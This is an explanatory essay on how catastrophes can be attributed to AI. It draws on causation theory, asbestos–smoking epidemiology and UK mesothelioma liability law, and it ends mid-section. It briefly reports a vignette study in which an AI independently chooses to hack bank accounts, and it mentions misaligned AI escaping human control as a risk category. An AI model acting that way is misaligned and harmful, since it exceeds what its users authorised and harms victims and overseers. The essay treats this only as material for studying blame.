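# How to attribute a catastrophe to AI when AI is involved in almost everything

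## What it can mean to say that AI caused a catastrophe

Causal attribution means assigning an outcome to one or more of its causes. Epidemiologists do it when they estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes, and courts do it when they decide who must pay for an injury. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes attribution harder because people use it for so many things. Scientists use it to plan experiments, armies to pick targets, banks to trade, and social media companies to choose what each user sees. Investigators who look for AI among the events that led to a pandemic, a war or a financial crisis will nearly always find it.

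When almost everyone uses AI, finding that it was in use is only weak evidence that it caused a catastrophe. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a pathogen escapes from a laboratory when one laboratory in ten uses AI. One in ten escapes unrelated to AI would still come from a laboratory that uses it, so finding that the laboratory used AI multiplies the odds that AI was responsible by ten. Once 95% of laboratories use AI, the same finding multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

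Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that cyberattacks, economic shocks and military errors all occur without advanced AI. An analyst therefore has to establish how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed in a particular setting.

### An invented epidemic

In a hypothetical case, someone releases an engineered pathogen, causing an epidemic that kills 2.0 million people. AI is involved at four points.

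| What AI did | Effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots helped people who wanted to carry out such an attack | The chance of an attack was 1% instead of 0.5% | The same world without chatbots |
| An AI monitoring system missed the outbreak | 0.5 million more deaths | The human monitors whom the system had replaced |
| Algorithms that choose what people read fed distrust, and fewer people took the vaccine | 0.6 million more deaths | The same news feeds without that effect |
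| AI designed a vaccine | 0.4 million fewer deaths | No AI-designed vaccine |

The effects on the death toll are additive, meaning that none changes the size of another. The final count of 2.0 million includes all of them.

The table contains all the facts, but people who accept every figure in it could still disagree about how many of those deaths AI caused.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI caused the epidemic" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that AI was present. That is true here, but it would also have been true if the monitoring system had raised the alarm on the first day.

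A second claim is that AI was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and its best-known modern version to David Lewis in 1973. Lewis held that when two separate events both happened, the second causally depends on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. Criminal and civil courts in the English-speaking world use essentially this test for what lawyers call cause in fact, according to the same encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law*.

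The but-for test counts a great many things as causes. The attacker's parents and whoever taught the attacker biology are but-for causes of the attack. This is one reason courts also require a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to carry liability. The result of the test also depends on how the outcome is described. The missed alarm was a but-for cause of a death toll as high as 2.0 million, but not of the epidemic itself, which had already begun. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about such an event has to choose between these descriptions in advance.

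The third claim is that AI raised the probability of the catastrophe or its severity. AI is then a contributing cause, which was not enough to produce the outcome alone. Lewis's own illustration was a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, which explodes if the counter registers enough clicks from a radioactive source within ten minutes. In a variant, someone turns a dial that lowers the number of clicks required, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, although the bomb had a small chance of exploding anyway. Lewis widened the definition to cover such cases, so that an effect also depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. The chatbots in the invented epidemic raised the chance of the outcome, as the dial did. Whether 0.5% is "much lower" than 1% is a matter of judgement, since the definition contains no figure.

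A thing can also be a but-for cause of a harm without making that kind of harm more likely. For example, a scheduling program might move a flight by an hour and, by chance, bring an infected passenger to a city that would otherwise have escaped an outbreak. The outbreak would not have happened without the program, but the program did not make outbreaks more likely in general. Courts in English-speaking countries tend not to hold defendants in this position liable, on the ground that they did not cause the harm.

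### The most important cause

The fourth claim is that AI was the main cause, the one to name in a headline. People argue about this claim most, and it depends on more than what would have happened without AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using short stories in which a person and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the person and the AI had each caused the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without each of them.

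In one version, the person ordered the AI to make money by hacking banks, and the AI obeyed. Participants gave the person an average causal rating of 82 and the AI 62. Their but-for judgements, however, did not differ significantly. They put the likelihood of the loss at about 24 without the person and 22 without the AI. In another version, the person asked only for money, and the AI chose on its own to hack. Participants then rated the AI at about 80 and the person at 51. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in the first version, so that the AI gave the order and a human carried it out, participants again rated the human as the greater cause.

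A further experiment added the company that had developed the AI to the story. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly where the AI had chosen the method. This happened even though the instructions did not require the scores to add up to a fixed total. Whom people judge to be the main cause therefore depends partly on who else the story includes.

The participants were paid online recruits in Britain and the United States who read about one kind of crime, and a court or commission of inquiry may reason more carefully. But the stories stated what each party did, so missing evidence cannot explain much of the pattern. Participants were responding to autonomy and intent. Two people can therefore agree on every counterfactual and still disagree about whether AI was the main cause.

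### One attack and many attacks

In 1,000 worlds like the one in the example, about five would suffer an attack without chatbots and about ten would with them. The claim that chatbots double the chance of an attack is a class-level attribution, meaning a claim about how much a factor changes the frequency or severity of a kind of event. "Smoking causes cancer" is another such claim.

Single-event attribution is a claim about what caused one particular event. A doubled rate doesn't establish such a claim, because it can't identify which of the ten attacks chatbots caused. To say anything firmer about one attack, investigators need to know whether the attacker consulted a chatbot, what it answered, and whether the attacker already had the same information in a book. They may find that the chatbot was decisive or that the attacker never used one, and the class-level figure would be correct either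 way.

The same difficulty arises within the epidemic. The 0.5 million extra deaths from the missed alarm are the difference between two totals, which doesn't identify the people who died because of it. Epidemiologists routinely work with such differences, often as an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur without one of the causes.

### Compared with what?

Every claim except that AI was merely present needs a baseline, an imagined world to compare with the actual one. The baseline may have no AI or different AI, and the choice between them can change the answer entirely.

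One possible baseline contains no AI. It removes the chatbots, the failed monitoring system and the algorithms that fed distrust, but also the vaccine, so AI gets credit for saving 0.4 million lives as well as blame for the deaths. A second baseline removes only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The feeds and the monitoring system could well run on older, narrower software, in which case they would remain, along with the 1.1 million deaths that followed from them. The vaccine may disappear if a frontier model designed it. A third baseline keeps the same chatbot but gives it better safeguards, so that it refuses to help with pathogens. This lowers the chance of an attack but not its death toll, and it may not lower the chance by much, since a determined attacker could turn to another company's model.

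Choosing a baseline also means deciding what would have been in place instead of AI. The figure of 0.5 million depends on the assumption that human monitors would have stayed at their posts. If the health ministry had been about to dismiss them anyway to save money, the right comparison is with no monitoring, and the AI system's failure caused no additional harm. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that measuring "uplift", the extra capability that AI gives to someone who wants to do harm, requires an explicit comparison, for instance between people with AI assistance and similar people with ordinary search tools.

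Public health researchers met this problem long ago. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of infant feeding in Nigeria, sets out four baselines that Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez devised for estimating the harm from a risk such as smoking:

- the theoretical minimum, the pattern of exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it;
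- the plausible minimum, a pattern one can at least imagine that would lower the risk;
- the feasible minimum, a pattern that some population has already achieved;
- the cost-effective minimum, what a set of affordable measures would bring about.

The theoretical minimum for tobacco is no smoking, but for AI it would still include the uses that save lives. In the invented epidemic, it would keep the vaccine and drop the rest. The feasible minimum is closer to what a regulator might demand, namely the safeguards that the most careful developer already has in place.

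Estimates of the harm AI causes also depend on whether the imagined change happens in the past or now. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, a worldwide study of disease in 2015, distinguishes attributable burden, the present harm that a different past would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future harm that a change made now could still prevent. The two can differ a great deal for AI. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, withdrawing it today does not undo the effects of publishing it. Courts need the attributable burden to award compensation, while a legislature deciding what to restrict needs to know the avoidable burden.

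### When removing one cause changes nothing

The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. In the textbook case, several assassins each fire a fatal shot at a victim at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so none of the shots is a but-for cause of the death. The same problem would arise if an attacker obtained complete instructions from two chatbots. Courts make an exception to the test and hold two culpable defendants liable when each did enough to cause the harm alone.

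A related case is pre-emption. Two assassins take aim, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The second would have fired if the first had not, so the death does not depend on the first assassin in the simple but-for sense. Lewis's answer was to trace a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin, but no such chain runs from the second. The law likewise holds only the first assassin liable for the death.

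This matters for AI because a developer can always reply that if its model had not helped, a competitor's would have. That may be true, but it does not absolve the company whose model did help, any more than it absolves the first assassin. If it is true, restricting that company alone would not have prevented the attack, though restricting every company might have.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

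Zwetsloot and Dafoe's influential essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) is about risks that persist whatever any single party does. At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI for an unethical end, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories tend to pick out only the last step in the causal chain, and that both rest on the assumption that the risk would fall considerably if one person, the criminal or the engineer, had behaved differently. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers how technology changes everyone's incentives and surroundings. They used the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

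Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so contributed to a war that few of them wanted. The railways ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

Their example for AI concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, states might lose that confidence and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI systems, but AI would still have raised the risk of it. The presence of an AI system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be a cause.

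The three perspectives can fit a single event. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Each perspective corresponds to a different baseline. The victim would have lived if the brake had been on, and the engineers would probably have left it on if they hadn't been under that pressure.

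Later classifications also allow for overlap. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risks, and expect most real cases to combine them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies most of them by whether a human or an AI system caused them. For 21% of the classified risks, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between the two. In the invented epidemic, the attack is misuse, the missed alarm looks like an accident, and the distrust is structural. The missed alarm would be structural too if ministries everywhere were replacing their monitors to save money.

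### Why the shares need not add up

In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates existential risks from risk factors. An existential risk, such as an asteroid, could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor contributes indirectly, by raising the probability of other catastrophes without being one itself. To measure a risk factor, Ord asks how far the total risk would fall if it were eliminated. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a guarantee against war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that, or one in sixty. This is far more than the risk from asteroids. The figures are rough personal estimates, but the method lets one compare indirect causes such as war with direct ones such as asteroids.

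AI can fall into either category. A system that escaped human control would be a direct risk, while the chatbots in the hypothetical epidemic are a risk factor for biological attack.

Ord adds that the shares of different risk factors "don't have to add to one", because the factors overlap. Suppose the total risk of some catastrophe is 10%, of which 2 percentage points come from war alone, 3 from AI alone, 4 from situations that need both, and 1 from neither. Abolishing war would remove 6 points, and abolishing AI would remove 7. These add up to 13, more than the total risk, because the 4 shared points are counted twice. If war were abolished first, abolishing AI would remove only 3 more points.

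Overdetermination lowers the sum instead. If war or AI alone would be enough to produce those 4 points, abolishing only one of them leaves the 4 points in place. War's share is then 2 and AI's is 3, and neither share includes the 4 points, because removing them requires abolishing both causes.

Some methods produce shares that add up to the total. One assigns each death wholly to a single cause, although *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China*, which describes this method, notes that most diseases have several causes. Another divides losses by domain, such as finance or health, instead of by cause. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the expected losses in each domain sum to the expected total, even if the domains are not independent, provided that no loss is counted twice. But each domain's figure must account for the domains' effects on one another, and it measures the damage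 in that domain, not how much damage removing AI would have prevented.

Ord also warned that almost everything is relevant to a large enough risk factor, so the concept can expand to include everything. "AI is a risk factor for war" can be misused in the same way as "AI was involved", unless someone says how much AI raises the risk and compared with what.

The problem of overlap is absent from the invented epidemic only because its effects on the death toll are assumed to be additive. In a real epidemic they would probably interact, meaning that two causes together do more than the sum of what each does alone. For example, refusing a vaccine leads to more deaths when the disease has already spread unnoticed for weeks. Even with additive effects, three of the four entries in the table are numbers of deaths, while the first is a probability. Anyone who wants a single figure for AI's part has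 to decide how to count a doubled chance of an attack once the attack has happened.

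## How epidemiology divides deaths between asbestos and smoking

Lung cancer among asbestos workers is the standard example of two causes that interact. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders long used as insulation, can cause lung cancer when inhaled. Smoking can too, and most of the workers smoked. A doctor can't tell from a tumour which of the two was responsible. Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, found no feature of a lung cancer, including its position, cell type and genes, that clearly separates the cases to which asbestos contributed from the rest. Epidemiologists therefore compare death rates between groups of people.

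Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published the best-known rates in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (1979). They followed members of an insulation workers' union from 1967 to 1976 and analysed those who had first worked with asbestos at least 20 years earlier. Their comparison group was 73,763 men of similar education from an American Cancer Society study, all of whom had worked around dust, fumes or similar hazards. The table gives lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year.

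| | Did not smoke | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Did not work with asbestos | 11.3 | 122.6 |
| Worked with asbestos | 58.4 | 601.6 |

*Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984), which reprints the rates, notes that they are standardised for age, so differences in age do not explain the pattern. Asbestos alone multiplied the death rate by 5.2 and smoking alone by 10.8. Each figure is a relative risk (RR), the rate with an exposure divided by the rate without it.

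If the two effects had added up, men with both exposures would have died at a rate of about 170. They died at three and a half times that rate. Multiplying the two relative risks predicts a rate of 634, which is much closer to the actual figure. There are plausible biological reasons why each exposure would worsen the effect of the other. According to Klebe and colleagues, asbestos fibres can carry carcinogens from smoke into lung cells, and smoke makes it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres.

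### The attributable fraction

Call the death rate among people with an exposure R₁, and the rate the same people would have had without it R₀. The exposure accounts for R₁ − R₀ of the deaths. Its attributable fraction is that number as a share of all the deaths in the group:

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − R₀/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR

For men who smoked and worked with asbestos, R₁ is 601.6. Without asbestos they would still have been smokers, so R₀ is 122.6, and the attributable fraction for asbestos is 1 − 122.6/601.6, or 80%. Without smoking they would still have been asbestos workers, so R₀ is 58.4, and the attributable fraction for smoking is 1 − 58.4/601.6, or 90%. The two fractions add up to 170%, although removing both exposures would have prevented only 98% of the deaths.

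The fraction measures attributable burden, which may be much larger than avoidable burden, the part that ending the exposure now would prevent. Innovations Report's *Asbestos exposure, asbestosis, and smoking combined greatly increase lung cancer risk* summarises a later study of insulators, in which there were 177 lung cancer deaths per 10,000 among current smokers and 90 among those who had quit within the past ten years. Quitting had roughly halved the rate, but never smoking would have cut it by far more.

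The 80% applies only to smokers who worked with asbestos. In a wider population, the fraction also depends on how common the exposure is. If a share p of the population is exposed and exposure multiplies risk by RR, the fraction is p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)), which *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* calls Levin's formula. Asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 4.9, so in a city where 1% of smokers had worked with it, it would account for about 4% of smokers' lung cancer deaths. By the same arithmetic, the share of disasters attributable to AI can rise because more people use AI, even if no single use becomes more dangerous.

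### Why the shares exceed 100%

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain such totals with a model of sufficient and component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable, and each condition is a component cause. In one of their examples, someone with poor balance from an old head injury breaks a hip falling on an icy path that has no handrail. If the injury, the ice and the missing handrail were all necessary, the fracture is wholly attributable to each of them.

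Lung cancer has four kinds of sufficient cause: those that include asbestos but not smoking, smoking but not asbestos, both, or neither. Each also has other components, such as inherited susceptibility, since many smokers never develop the disease. Men with both exposures can fall ill in any of the four ways, and subtraction divides their death rate of 601.6 among them.

| Sufficient cause includes | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Share |
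|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.3 | 1.9% |
| Asbestos only | 58.4 − 11.3 = 47.1 | 7.8% |
| Smoking only | 122.6 − 11.3 = 111.3 | 18.5% |
| Both (interaction) | 431.9 | 71.8% |

Both shares include the 431.9 deaths from interaction: asbestos gets 7.8% + 71.8%, and smoking gets 18.5% + 71.8%.

Rothman and Greenland point out that the total can keep rising without limit as more causes are counted. They recall that in the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics answered that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already explained most cases, leaving much less than 40% to be explained by work. This reply was fallacious because it assumed that each cancer has only one cause. It would be equally fallacious to argue that because human error explains 80% of accidents, AI can explain at most 20%.

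A cause also has a larger effect in a population where the other causes it acts with are more common. Asbestos causes 479 additional deaths per 100,000 smokers each year, but 47 per 100,000 non-smokers. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the point with yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain, varies the feed and concludes that diet is the cause. The trait requires both the genes and the diet, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation to either.

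The subtraction in the table assumes that no man had two sufficient causes at the same time. Some probably did, so their deaths were overdetermined. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows that comparing rates then understates how often a cause operated, and can even make a true cause look harmless.

### Dividing the interaction

Someone who has to split a bill needs shares that add up to 100%. Eide and Gefeller introduced a way to calculate them in 1995, and Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) later restated it in explicitly causal terms in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*. The method calculates how much the death rate would fall as each cause is removed in turn. Removing asbestos first lowers the rate by 479.0, and then removing smoking lowers it by another 111.3. In the reverse order, removing smoking lowers the rate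 by 543.2 and removing asbestos lowers it by another 47.1. Each reduction divided by the original rate is a sequential attributable fraction.

The average attributable fraction is the mean over all possible orders. It attributes (479.0 + 47.1)/2, or about 263 deaths, to asbestos and (543.2 + 111.3)/2, or about 327, to smoking. Asbestos therefore accounts for 44% of the deaths and smoking for 54%, with 2% left as background. With two causes, this is the same as giving each half of the interaction. Game theorists call this method the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the members of a coalition.

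The number of possible orders grows quickly as causes are added. Ferguson and colleagues analysed ten risk factors for stroke, which can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, and they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders. They also had to model how the risk factors affect one another. For example, a better diet lowers blood pressure, so removing poor diet first leaves less high blood pressure to remove.

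The equal split is a convention. It gives the same weight to every order of removing the two causes, and no measurement of death rates could confirm or refute that choice. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each cause does alone would instead give asbestos 29% and smoking 69%. Klebe and colleagues reject any division, arguing that the interaction by definition belongs to neither cause separately.

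Shapley shares also depend on which causes the analyst lists. Suppose all 431.9 deaths from interaction also required a particular inherited susceptibility. If the analyst adds it to the list, those deaths are split three ways and the share for asbestos drops from 44% to 32%, though the effect of asbestos hasn't changed. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly blamed the user less when the story included the AI's developer. The shares also don't predict what a policy would achieve. Removing asbestos would have spared 80% of the men who died after both exposures, although its share is only 44%.

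### From a group to one person

Suppose one of these men dies of lung cancer and his widow sues the asbestos company. In 1988, Greenland and Robins argued against reading the 80% as the probability that asbestos caused his disease. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that they distinguished the excess fraction, which epidemiologists usually estimate, from the etiologic fraction, the share of cases to which the exposure contributed. The etiologic fraction includes people who would have developed the disease anyway, but later.

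Suppose 20 of 100 asbestos workers die of lung cancer by age 70, compared with 10 of 100 similar people who never worked with asbestos. The relative risk is 2 and the attributable fraction is 50%. Asbestos may have caused ten additional deaths and had no effect on the other ten. Or it may also have made the other ten happen earlier, for example at 60 instead of 69, and so contributed to all 20. The probability of causation, meaning the chance that the exposure contributed to a given person's disease, is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the number of deaths by age 70 is the same in both.

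*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* contains a more extreme case with two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later in the study. B and B's twin both survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened A's death. Using dates of death instead of a count does not solve the problem in general, because an earlier onset shows up only partly in the rates.

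Many courts have nevertheless treated the attributable fraction as the probability of causation. In civil cases the plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The attributable fraction exceeds 50% exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2, so courts came to use a doubled risk as the threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* quotes an early American example, Cook v. United States (1982), about people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, any given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine. An appeal court rejected a similar "doubling dose" analysis in 1999, in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk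 and doubling dose*, called equating the two quantities one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and noted that the error had entered precedents and legislation.

*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, treats the attributable fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 then implies a probability above 50%, provided that the study was sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it, but a relative risk below 2 does not imply a probability below 50%. If only 12 of the 100 workers had died by 70, the relative risk would be 1.2, but asbestos could still have hastened most of those deaths. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* concludes that proof requires a doubled risk only under restrictive biological assumptions.

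For an insulator who smoked, the relative risk is 4.9 for asbestos and 10.3 for smoking, so under the rule each was more likely than not a cause of the same death. Both can be causes, but that is little use to a court that wants to name only one. The rule also favours defendants whose victims were already at high risk. If asbestos and smoking did not interact, and asbestos added 47.1 deaths per 100,000 among smokers and non-smokers alike, its relative risk would be 5.2 for a non-smoker and only 1.4 for a smoker. The non-smoker's family would win and the smoker's would lose, although asbestos caused deaths at the same rate in both groups.

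### How later studies revised the interaction

The rate for asbestos alone, 58.4, is based on only four lung cancer deaths that Hammond and his colleagues found among people who had never smoked (Muscat et al., 1995). By the usual method for small counts, four deaths are compatible with a true rate between about 16 and 150. If the other three rates are right, the interaction would still account for more than half of the deaths at either end of that range. The estimate of 80% for asbestos does not use this rate.

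Markowitz and colleagues later studied 2,377 insulators from the early 1980s onwards and found a combined relative risk of about 28 instead of 53. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) pooled 17 studies and found combined relative risks below 9. Some of the 17 were cohort studies, which follow a group over time, and the others were case-control studies, which compare patients with people without the disease. The last three columns of the table below apply the formulas above to each set of relative risks.

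| Source of figures | RR, asbestos alone | RR, smoking alone | RR, both | Attributable to asbestos | Attributable to smoking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.17 | 10.85 | 53.24 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.3 | 28 | 63% | 81% | 48% |
| Pooled cohort studies | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 28% | 69% | 9% |
| Pooled case-control studies | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 35% | 80% | 27% |

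In the pooled figures, asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by only about 1.4 or 1.5. A smoker's claim that meets the requirement of a relative risk above 2 under the 1979 figures would therefore fail under the pooled ones.

Differences in exposure probably explain some of the spread. Markowitz and colleagues separated insulators with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, from those without it. Among smokers without asbestosis, the relative risk was 14.4, close to the 12.9 predicted by adding the separate effects of asbestos and smoking. Among smokers with asbestosis, it was 36.8, more than double what addition predicts. Klebe and colleagues report these results, note that the study drew criticism, and regard asbestosis mainly as a sign of heavy exposure. The interaction may therefore be strongest in the most heavily exposed workers, who included many of the 1979 insulators. By contrast, *Mortality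 from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers* found about as many lung cancer deaths in a group of asbestos-exposed workers as their smoking alone would predict.

Researchers still disagree about whether the two risks multiply. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes*, which pooled 14 case-control studies with more than 17,000 patients, found that in men the joint effect was larger than the sum and consistent with the product. In the pooled cohorts in the table, the joint effect is only about half the product. Part of the disagreement comes from wording. "No multiplicative interaction" can mean that the risks do not multiply, but statisticians also use it when the joint risk does not depart from the product, which means that the risks do multiply. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* applies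 the phrase to British asbestos workers, while Klebe and colleagues cite British workers as confirmation that the risks multiply.

### What data the method needs

To separate the effects of two causes, researchers need data on deaths and years of observation for all four combinations of exposure. If they have too few non-smoking asbestos workers, they can't estimate the interaction precisely, however many smokers they include. The groups must also be alike in other respects, or researchers must measure and adjust for the differences. Hammond and his colleagues, for instance, had records of their comparison group only until 1972, so they raised its death rates to match the national trend up to 1976. Exposure records must also be accurate. Because smoking multiplies the risk by about ten, even one or two smokers recorded as non-smokers could badly distort a rate based on four deaths.

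Data on AI and catastrophes meet few of these conditions. If 95% of laboratories use AI, the remaining 5% are a small and probably unusual comparison group. The exposure also keeps changing, since a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026 differ far more than two batches of asbestos. Above all, there are too few catastrophes to calculate a rate. The method is better suited to frequent harms such as fraud or computer break-ins, if investigators record whether AI was involved and can find similar organisations that adopted it at different times.

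For rare events, R₀ has to come from a model instead of a comparison group. Climate scientists do this for extreme weather by simulating a world without human greenhouse gas emissions and using the result as R₀ in the same formula.

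## How courts assign liability for mesothelioma

Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually begins in the lining of the lungs. Nearly every case comes from asbestos, so courts usually have to decide whose asbestos was responsible rather than whether another substance was. The first malignant cell typically appears 30 years or more after exposure. By the time of a lawsuit, the victim may have worked for several employers, some of which no longer exist.

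The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard three such claims together in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). Each victim had worked for a series of employers that had wrongly exposed him to asbestos dust. Lord Phillips later quoted the medical evidence in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Experts could not tell whether one fibre, a few or many had started the tumour. They knew that heavier exposure raised the risk, but that more asbestos did not worsen the disease once it had begun. If employers A and B both exposed a worker, A's fibres alone might have started the tumour, or B's alone, or both together. The experts regarded none of these as more likely than the others. The worker therefore couldn't show that either employer was a but-for cause, and for this reason the Court of Appeal had dismissed all three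 claims.

The House of Lords reversed that decision and made an exception to the but-for test. An employer was liable if its breach of duty had materially (more than trivially) increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might then pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought it far more unjust to leave the victims with nothing.

### Rival causes of the same kind

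Two earlier cases show the limits of the exception. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a brick kiln worker developed dermatitis from brick dust. His employer was not at fault for the dust at work, but it had negligently failed to provide showers, so he cycled home with dust on his skin. He won, although nobody could tell whether showers would have prevented the dermatitis. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after hospital staff negligently gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions, none of them the hospital's fault, could also have blinded him. The House of Lords overturned a judgment in his favour because failing to guard against one of five possible causes is not evidence that it, rather than one of the others, caused the harm.

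In *Fairchild*, most of the judges distinguished *McGhee*, where brick dust was the only candidate agent, from *Wilsher*, where there were five. Lord Hoffmann restated the limit in the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) as a requirement that the rival cause work through the same mechanism. The exception would therefore not cover a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. An insulator who smoked would have to prove causation in some other way, such as by showing that asbestos more than doubled the risk. Lord Phillips later suggested that a doubled risk is unnecessary if asbestos and smoke acted together to cause the cancer, because asbestos then contributed to the disease itself and not merely to the risk of it.

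### Ten years out of forty

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. Wrongdoers who cause the same indivisible injury are normally jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. That wrongdoer can then claim contributions from the others, but must cover their shares if they are bankrupt.

Mr Barker, whose estate brought the 2006 case, had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent. The lower courts held the second, which had become part of Corus, liable for the full damages, less 20% for Mr Barker's carelessness about his own safety while self-employed. The House of Lords sent the case back for a new calculation. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that nobody had proved that Corus caused the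 disease, only that it had created a risk, so it should pay in proportion to that risk. A worker who never fell ill would still have no claim. Although the disease itself could not be divided, the chance of getting it could, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one.

Take a worker with 40 years of exposure, 10 of them at employer A, 10 at B and 20 at C. His damages are £200,000, and C is insolvent and uninsured.

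| Rule | A pays | B pays | The worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Proportional liability (*Barker*) | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |

Under *Barker*, A pays a quarter of the damages because it accounts for a quarter of the exposure. In the last row, the worker can collect the whole £200,000 from A, which then recovers half from B because their periods were equal.

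Years of exposure only approximate risk, so Lord Hoffmann allowed for adjustments for the intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos. If A's workshop was twice as dusty as the others, its 10 years count as 20 out of 50, and its share rises to 40%, or £80,000.

Under proportional liability, victims bear the shares of insolvent employers, and those shares can be very large. Mr Patterson, whose case the judges heard with Barker's, had spent 83% of his exposure period at two companies. Those companies and their insurers were insolvent, so his family could recover only about 17% of the damages.

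Parliament restored full liability the same year. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, anyone liable for negligently exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for the whole of the damage, even if the victim also encountered asbestos elsewhere. Courts divide contributions among the employers by length of exposure, unless the employers agree on another basis or the court considers a different basis more appropriate. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* added payments for people who have no employer or insurer left to sue.

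Section 3 covers only mesothelioma. Hansard's *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026) records a March 2026 debate in which a member of Parliament asked the government to change the law to treat people with lung cancer from asbestos at work the same way.

### Full liability for a small added risk

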